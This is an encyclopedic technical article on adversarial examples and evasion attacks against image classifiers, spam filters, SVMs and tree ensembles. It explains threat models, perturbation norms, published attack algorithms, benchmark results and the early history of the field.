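# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and classical machine learning

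## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, although a person would judge the input as before. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a program that had classified the picture correctly now assigns it to another class. Attackers can also alter spam, malicious software, speech and text in this way. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, because the attacker changes inputs after training and leaves the training data alone. An attack that corrupts the training data is called a poisoning attack.

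Adversarial examples also interest people who expect no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary searching for it might find it quickly.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

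A classifier maps a vector of numbers, called features, to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, the features are the pixel values. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The model computes a score (or logit) for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. With only two classes, the model needs just one number g(x) for an input x, and its answer depends on whether g(x) is above or below zero. The points where g(x) equals zero form the decision boundary.

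Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to lower a loss, which is large when the model does badly on an example. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the example's true class, y. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

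An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. The software that trains the network can also compute this gradient.

A linear classifier with three features shows how an adversarial perturbation works. Let g(x) = w·x + b with weights w = (1, 3, −2), and take an input where g = −0.3, which puts it in class A. The gradient of g is w at every point. Adding the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2) changes g by 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 0.5, so g becomes 0.2 and the classifier now assigns the input to class B. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, so an attacker has to recompute it as the input changes or use an approximation that is accurate only near the point where it was computed.

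### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To put a number on "too small to notice", researchers mostly use Lp norms. For p of 1 or more, the Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L-infinity is the limit as p grows. L0 counts the nonzero entries of δ and is called a norm, although it isn't strictly one, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. The table applies four of these measures to the perturbation above. Its last column gives the most that an attacker with a budget of that size could add to g in the linear example.

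| Norm | What it measures | Value for (0.1, 0, −0.2) | Largest rise in g on that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 2 | unlimited, unless the features have a fixed range |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √0.05 ≈ 0.224 | about 0.84 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The best attack depends on the norm. An L1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the second feature, whose weight is largest in magnitude. An L2 attacker moves along w, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. An L-infinity attacker moves every feature by the full 0.2 allowed, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

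For images with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common L-infinity budget is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on the usual whole-number scale from 0 to 255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used this budget for its fixed-budget tests on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for data with binary features, and point out that for malware the size of the change may not matter at all as long as the program still does its harm. They also call the norm-bounded setting a highly limited representation of real threats, though a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

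### The two forms of the attack problem

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and J is the loss. Dong and colleagues give the two problems that nearly all attacks are designed to solve.

1. Fixed budget: among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, find the one that maximises J(x′, y).
2. Smallest perturbation: among all x′ that the model gets wrong, find the one that minimises ‖x′ − x‖ₚ.

In the linear example, the second problem has an exact answer. The attacker must raise g by slightly more than 0.3, which takes a perturbation of about 0.05 in L-infinity (0.3 divided by the sum of the absolute weights), 0.08 in L2 or 0.1 in L1. For deep networks, solving either problem exactly is usually intractable, so practical attacks use approximate searches. If a search fails, the attacker cannot tell from that alone whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search was poor.

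Each form can be converted into the other. If the smallest adversarial perturbation is known for every test image, counting those below ε gives the number of images on which an attack succeeds at that budget, for any ε. In the other direction, a binary search over ε, running the fixed-budget attack at each step, finds the lowest budget at which the attack works.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

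The usual way of describing an attacker comes from computer security and predates the work on deep networks. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes, using as their running example a system that learns to flag network intrusions. Influence is causative if the attacker tampers with the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes or analyses the finished system. Specificity ranges from targeted, meaning aimed at one point or a few, to indiscriminate. The security violation concerns either integrity (an intrusion passes as normal) or availability (the system makes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that it becomes useless). Evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues later used the taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter.

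Those axes only classify attacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gives a way to compute them. It describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and from this derives an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the classifier's output g(x), where positive means malicious, while staying within a distance d_max of the original sample. The paper tests this on malware in PDF files.

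**Goal.** An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, but in some settings they are the only ones that matter. A malware author, for example, wants malware classified as harmless and has no use for the opposite error. The image literature uses "targeted" to refer to the choice of wrong class, but Barreno and colleagues use it to describe which inputs the attacker cares about. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls the choice of inputs "attack specificity" and the choice of wrong class "error specificity". Most papers on images don't make this distinction, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

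The attacker must also decide how confidently the model should misclassify the sample. Biggio and colleagues observe that a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can move the threshold slightly. A sample misclassified with high confidence still works after such a change. It is also more likely to work when the attacker's knowledge of the model is inexact, as it usually is outside a laboratory.

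**Knowledge.** Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is the white-box case. One who lacks the parameters can gather similar data, label it by querying the victim model if the victim allows queries, train a surrogate model on the result and attack that. Dong and colleagues sort the possibilities by what the attacker can use:

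- white-box: the architecture, the parameters, the loss gradient and the details of any defence;
- transfer: no access to the model, but the training data, from which to train a surrogate;
- score: the output probabilities for a limited number of queries;
- decision: only the predicted class for each query.

They call the last three "black-box", a broad label that includes attackers who know a good deal, such as one who has the victim's training data. Biggio and Roli object that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for, roughly what data it was trained on, and which changes to an input might have an effect. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that the features are the pixels.

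There are good reasons to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, even though few real attackers do. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system and that only a replaceable key is secret (Kerckhoffs' principle), and Carlini and colleagues want the same standard for defences against adversarial examples. A classifier that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Secrecy also may not last, because an attacker can learn about a classifier by probing it. Barreno and colleagues noted that this could take a number of queries proportional to the size of the input space if the type of classifier is unknown, but that a few well-chosen queries might be enough for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm.

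The attacker's **capability** is what they can change, as distinct from what they can see. For images, researchers usually assume the attacker can change every pixel within the budget. Other domains have stricter limits. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so Biggio and colleagues allow constraints under which a feature can increase but never decrease. Added content may also shift several features at once. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) criticises researchers for often treating both knowledge and capability as either present or absent.

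*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current reference version of the scheme. It is the AI 100-2 taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in a new edition in March 2025, and it aims to unify the earlier frameworks. It treats predictive systems such as classifiers separately from generative ones, and classifies attacks on predictive systems by stage (training or deployment), goal, capability and knowledge. The goals are the two from 2006 plus privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. There are six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit" that marks whether the attacker can set the labels of training samples. Evasion is an integrity violation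 at deployment that requires control of the test data, and its black-box variant uses query access.

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or, for everything in between, gray-box. By their definitions, an attacker who has data like the training set but no parameters is gray-box, while Dong and colleagues would call the same attacker black-box. The guidance from Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and has not ended such differences in usage, so listing what the attacker has is safer than relying on a label.

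### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers, robust accuracy and attack success rate, summarise most experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Dong and colleagues define attack success rate differently for untargeted and targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, it is the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong. For a targeted attack, it is the share of all inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Robust accuracy and attack success rate therefore need not add up to 100%. Some other papers count any change of label as a success, even if the model was wrong before the attack.

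Measurements by the same researchers show that neither number means much without its conditions. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 models under untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The white-box and transfer columns both use the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small steps along the input gradient. The score column uses NES, which estimates that gradient from at most 20,000 queries.

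| Model | No attack | White-box BIM | Transfer BIM | Score-based NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, trained on adversarial examples | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
| TRADES, a variant of such training | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| RSE, random noise inside the network | 86.1 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 |

The undefended network's robust accuracy at this budget is 0% against an attacker who has its parameters and 70% against one who must work from a surrogate. The untargeted success rate falls from 100% to roughly 24% (22.3 points lost out of 92.6, assuming that the attack turns no wrong answer into a right one). Someone who tested only by transfer would conclude that adversarial training achieves nothing, because PGD-AT and the undefended model have about the same robust accuracy in that test. RSE is the best of the four defences against NES,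 but its robust accuracy against a white-box attacker is much lower than that of both adversarially trained models.

The budget matters as much. Under white-box BIM, the median perturbation needed to fool the undefended network was 0.002, about half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so a budget of 8/255 is about fifteen times what a typical image requires. The budget can also change which defense ranks higher. Against white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets, much as Biggio and Roli do in their security evaluation curves. Carlini and colleagues add that the curve should extend until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does, the attack is probably flawed, because an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the whole image.

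Even when the attacker's budget and knowledge are stated, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better search may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Another model in the benchmark, an ensemble called ADP, kept 12.2% accuracy under white-box BIM but only 2.4% under 𝒩ATTACK, which used only the model's scores. BIM must therefore have missed some adversarial examples, even though it had full access to the model.

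Recent surveys repeat this advice. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a review of twenty years of the field, ask researchers to report standard and robust accuracy under equal budgets and to disclose limits on queries and computation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, rejects direct comparison of success rates across threat models, which are sets of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Attacks should also be judged under the threat model that the defence claims to cover. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's designers claim robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an example that stays within 0.1 in L-infinity but exceeds the L2 limit is worth publishing but does not break the defence.

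## Evading spam filters, support vector machines and tree ensembles

Spammers were evading learned classifiers before researchers had a theory of evasion. Filters based on naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, worked well until spammers learned to insert words typical of ordinary mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters were updated to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game between the spammer and the filter's operator. The spammer gains a fixed amount for every spam message that gets through and loses some for every change made to it. The operator receives a small penalty for missing spam and a much larger one for blocking legitimate mail.

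### Spam filtering as a game

Naive Bayes treats words as statistically independent within each class, which makes it a linear classifier. Each feature xᵢ adds log[P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)] to a total, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary tries to lower the total to the threshold with the least effort. If every added word takes equal effort, the best strategy is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the message passes. If the effort varies, for instance because longer words take more, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues closely approximate the solution by rounding the log-odds to whole numbers and computing, one feature at a time, the least effort needed to lower the total by each possible amount.

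One of their tests used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message. Before any attack, the filter missed 94 spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

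The paper also proposes a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, this filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal adversary would have turned into it. This cut the misses to 93 against added words and 164 against synonyms. However, the test strongly favours the defence, because the adversary knows the original naive Bayes model perfectly but doesn't know that the operator has replaced it. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns with added words, they never settled into fixed strategies. Overused "good" words stopped helping spam get through, so the adversary dropped them, and they became useful again.

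### Learning a filter's weak points from its answers

Few spammers know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker only the ability to send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and looks for an accepted message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. For a linear filter whose features can take any value, the attack has four steps:

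1. Change the features of the blocked message, one at a time, to match the accepted one. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight.
2. Use a binary search on that feature to find a point very close to the decision boundary.
3. Move a known distance from the boundary, then vary each other feature until the verdict flips. The change needed gives that feature's relative weight.
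4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, just far enough to cross the boundary.

The last step is the L1 attack from the three-feature example, using the attacker's estimates of the weights. The attacker can bring the total change as close to the minimum as they like, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

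Words in an email are either present or absent, so the attacker can't vary them gradually, and even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek's attack avoids this problem because it doesn't need to estimate the filter's weights. It starts from a message the filter accepts and lists its differences from the ideal spam. It then repeatedly tries to undo one difference, or to replace two with a single new one, and keeps any change the filter still accepts. When the filter rejects every such change, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences. If a solution with fewer than half as many differences existed, its most useful difference would outweigh the two least useful ones in the current message, and the search would have found a replacement.

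They tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (logistic regression). In over half the runs, the attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst run it changed 50% more. But the median attack on naive Bayes with a 23,000-word dictionary took 261,000 queries to change 23 words. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker failed at the first step.

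That is a lot of queries for one message, so Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes how to spread them over many messages by finding a list of words that a spammer can add to any message. The simpler version finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds dictionary words one at a time, and keeps those that get it through. The other version uses more queries and also ranks the good words by pairing them with spammy ones and checking which outweighs the other. The table shows how many added words get half of the currently blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

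| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public English texts, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used so many of them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false alarm rate, but nine words were enough to get spam past it. Some of its features had very large weights, which help an attacker who can find them.

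Retraining was the only remedy that worked. Before retraining, the attack with the best words reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old word list, and Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

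### Following the gradient

Methods built for linear classifiers don't carry over to curved decision boundaries. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 requires only that the classifier's output g(x) have a gradient. It starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and lowers an objective F, which in the simplest version is just g:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and scale it to length 1.
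2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until F stops falling appreciably.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is always w. A support vector machine (SVM) compares the input with stored training points xᵢ, called support vectors, and computes g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b. Here yᵢ is +1 for malicious points and −1 for benign ones, αᵢ is a learned weight, and k is a measure of similarity. The usual choice for a curved boundary is the radial basis function (RBF), k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which gives

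∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

Stepping against this gradient moves the sample away from malicious support vectors and towards benign ones. A support vector's effect on the step shrinks quickly with its distance from the sample. With γ = 1, the exponential factor for a support vector three units away is about 0.0001.

This can leave the search stranded. Training constrains g where there are training samples, but has little influence on its value in empty parts of the feature space. Descent may wander into such a region and stop on flat ground while g is still positive. If the attacker is working from a surrogate model, the surrogate is also least reliable there. Biggio and colleagues therefore add an estimate of how densely benign samples populate the neighbourhood:

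F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n benign samples known to the attacker, k is now a function that is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets the distance over which k stays large, and λ sets the term's weight. They call it the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. The term makes the attack's path less direct, so evasion may take more changes. Without the term, a linear SVM soon classified an altered handwritten "3" as a "7", although the image looked little like a 7. Adding the term produced a final image that looked like a mixture of the two digits.

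Biggio and colleagues mainly tested the attack on malware in PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files split evenly between training and testing. The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords. The attack could add up to d_max keywords but could not remove any. They fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and measured how much malware went undetected.

The linear SVM missed almost all malicious PDFs after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Because its gradient never changes, the attack kept adding the most useful keyword, usually /Linearized, until the count reached a cap of 100, and would then have moved on to the next. The RBF SVM was somewhat harder to evade. Attackers without access to the model did nearly as well as those with it, using a surrogate trained on only 100 samples labelled by the target model. The attack computes keyword counts rather than finished files, but the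 counts are easy to produce. For example, an attacker can raise the /Comment count by inserting comments.

The neural network appeared much more robust than either SVM because the attack's search stopped too early. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which puts a factor of g(1 − g) into the gradient. When the network gives a file a 99.9% probability of being malicious, that factor is about 0.001, and similar factors from the hidden layer can shrink the gradient further. The attack rescales the gradient to length 1, but each step still barely changes g, so for most malicious files the search ended after a few steps. The attack evaded the network far more often when the mimicry term gave it a direction. The term also helped against some RBF SVMs, but it only slowed the attack against linear ones.

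Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that gradient descent can also fail against RBF SVMs, depending on the kernel parameter γ. They trained two models on a toy problem, with γ set to 100 and 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent reached the first model's boundary from two starting points. From the same points on the second model, it either moved away from the boundary or took many more steps. On digits and spam, a small decrease in γ caused a sudden jump in the attack's success rate. They therefore recommend choosing γ to make evasion harder without reducing accuracy. This defends against plain gradient descent, but the same paper proposes a different search for problems with several classes, which follows the gradient of the ratio between two class scores and can succeed more often.

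### Trees, which have no useful gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as x₀ < 2, and outputs the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, and the sign of the total f(x) decides the class. The total is constant except for jumps where a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, knew of only one earlier attack on such models, a genetic algorithm for altering malicious PDFs.

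Evading a tree ensemble is NP-hard in the worst case, even if the attacker doesn't care how large the perturbation is. The proof uses 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause involves three variables. The proof turns each clause into a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false, where m is the number of clauses. If every clause is true, the trees' outputs sum to m. If even one is false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Finding an input with a positive sum therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. Trees trained on real data may be much easier to attack than trees built for this proof.

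Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest perturbation by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable pᵢ is 1 if the answer to the i-th threshold question is yes and 0 otherwise, and variables lⱼ mark the leaf that each tree reaches. Constraints keep the answers consistent with each other, select exactly one leaf per tree, and require the total to change sign. The distance can also be written in terms of the pᵢ, because the smallest change that moves a feature into a new interval takes it to the nearest edge of that interval.

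Their example has one tree and two features. The tree first tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₀ < 1 and outputs −2 for yes and 1 for no. If not, it tests whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −1 for yes and 2 for no. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ holds because any x₀ below 1 is also below 2. The input (0, 3) gets −2, and the attacker needs a total of at least 0. The squared L2 distance from this input is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

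| Leaf value | Answers (p₀, p₁, p₂) | Nearest input | Squared distance | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0, 3) | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 3) | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | (2, 3) | 4 | yes |
| −1 | 0, 0, 1 | just below (2, 1) in x₁ | 8 | no |

The best answer is (1, 3). Under L0, (2, 3) would be equally good, since it also changes just one feature.

Solving the program can be slow for large models, so the paper adds a greedy search for small L0 perturbations. At each step, the search makes the single-feature change that raises f the most, until the sign of f flips. To avoid running the whole ensemble for every candidate change, it sends a partly specified input down each tree, tracks which values would lead to each branch, and abandons any path that requires changing a second feature. It visits each node at most once per step.

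Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, about the same as the neural network and the RBF SVM, but they could be fooled with the smallest perturbations under all four norms. The RBF SVM seemed the hardest to fool. The comparison with the RBF SVM and the neural network is not quite fair, because the solver couldn't handle those two and the researchers had to use approximate searches, which may have missed smaller perturbations. But the solver found optimal perturbations for the linear models, and the trees could be fooled with smaller ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that adversarial examples arise because models behave too linearly, since trees are highly nonlinear.

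The same paper tests adversarial boosting, a method meant to make boosted trees harder to fool. Before adding each new tree, the method runs the greedy attack on all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each, and adds the results to the training set with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, training had included more than 11 million altered images, and the model's error rate had fallen slightly, to 0.20%. Fooling the model now took more changed pixels than fooling even the RBF SVM. But when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance, it was easier to fool than the original trees.

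The solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the reported distances are the best it found in an hour, and the true minimum could be smaller. The gain under L0 is therefore uncertain, and the losses under the other norms are at least as large as reported.

### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to 2004 and count the altered spam of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They say the field's main misconception is that it began in 2014, the year they give for the discovery of adversarial examples in deep image networks. In their view, deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered effects that security researchers had already studied at length. They also point out that spammers soon attacked image analysis. From 2005 spammers hid their text inside pictures, and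 when filters began to read the pictures, they added noise to keep the filters from recognizing the text.

Biggio and Roli both worked on the 2013 attack and so have a stake in this, but others also credit the paper. Han and Rubinstein call it the first to produce adversarial samples by gradient descent, and Kantchelian and colleagues take their definition of the evasion problem from it. Biggio and colleagues say Golland's earlier technique for interpreting kernel classifiers inspired their approach.

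Security researchers have a strong claim to the methods, but a weaker one to the finding that drew so much attention to deep networks, that a change too small to see could alter the answer. The earlier attacks weren't designed to show this. A spammer needs the message to stay readable and the advertisement to work, but doesn't much mind if the recipient notices twenty strange words at the end.

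## The first demonstrations in deep image networks, 2013 to 2015

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small to see could alter a classifier's answer. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples". It tests an assumption behind much work on image recognition, that for a training image x there should be some small radius ε such that the model gives the correct class a high probability at every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The reason for expecting this is that tiny changes to a photograph don't normally change what it shows.

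### The L-BFGS attack

For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is a targeted version of the smallest-perturbation problem. Since it is too hard to solve exactly, they replace it with an easier one:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

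The first term penalises large perturbations. The second is the network's usual loss, computed as if l were the true label, so it falls as the network assigns l a higher probability. For each value of c, the attack minimises the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. It then checks whether the network outputs l, and repeats with other values of c.

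The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works. But c multiplies the size term, so a small c gives large perturbations, and the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that still succeeds. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation. Carlini and Wagner later found smaller perturbations with a reworked version of the attack.

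Szegedy and colleagues report finding a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. On AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The published examples include varied photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after the change. The attack also worked on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on those features failed to recognise cars in the altered images.

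The most detailed measurements are on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Random noise does less damage because it almost never points in a harmful direction.

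A distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool a linear classifier, about the same as for the networks with hidden layers, so depth wasn't the cause of the vulnerability. Very strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the required distortion to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified 20% of ordinary test images.

### Fooling a network the attacker never saw

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model on the examples made for the others. In the table, rows give the model the examples were made for, and columns give the model tested. The entries are error rates in per cent on altered training images, except in the last row, which gives each model's error on the unaltered images. A "100-100-10" network has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs.

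| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
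| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Adversarial examples did not transfer equally well in both directions. Those made for the 100-100-10 network caused 28.9% error on the weakly regularised linear classifier, while those made for that classifier caused only 2% error on the network. Part of this gap arises because the linear classifier misclassifies 6.7% of the unaltered images, but most of the gap remains after accounting for that.

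The last row also affects how to read the second column of errors. The strongly regularised classifier gets 21.1% of the 100-100-10 examples wrong, about the same as its 21.2% error without any attack, so the attack did not transfer. Examples made for that classifier transfer best, but their distortion is also more than twice that of most of the others, so the table can't separate the effect of the source model from the effect of the distortion.

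All these models learned from the same images, so they might have shared mistakes peculiar to that sample. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 and trained a 100-100-10 network on each. The second network misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered test images and 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first. Scaling the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised its error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of that size. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half as the first, was fooled much more often, misclassifying 26.2% of the examples before scaling and 98% after.

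The jump after scaling makes sense because an attack that minimises distortion stops as soon as the example crosses the source model's boundary, and another model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Biggio and colleagues had given the same reason for preferring samples that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

### How unstable can a network be?

The paper also bounds how far a small change in the input can move a network's output. The bound for each layer k is a number Lₖ such that any two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most Lₖd apart. Most units in AlexNet compute max(0, t), which never increases distances, so Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, doesn't increase distances either. The bound for the whole network is the product of the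 bounds for its layers.

For AlexNet's eight weight layers, these bounds range from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, not counting the normalisation steps between some of the layers. A bound that large puts almost no limit on how much a small change to the input can alter the output. It doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though, because the worst case for one layer need not coincide with the worst case for the next. Small bounds would guarantee stability, so Szegedy and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's bound during training.

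Szegedy et al. (2013) could not firmly explain how a network could do so well on test images and still have an adversarial example next to nearly every one. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. Two of them, Goodfellow and Szegedy, soon dropped this idea. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an MNIST digit along one adversarial direction and found that the wrong answers held over a wide range of step sizes. As the steps grew and the image stopped looking like a digit, the network's predictions became more extreme.

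### Confident answers to meaningless images

Szegedy and colleagues had changed a network's answer without changing the picture's meaning. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, presented at a conference in 2015, produced "fooling images", which had no recognisable meaning but which networks classified with confidence. These aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because there is no original picture whose correct label should stay the same.

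Their search imitates evolution and needs only the network's outputs. It keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step, it picks one of these images at random and mutates it. If the network gives the new image a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's stored image, the new image replaces the stored one. The best "lizard" image can therefore have descendants that become the best images for other classes.

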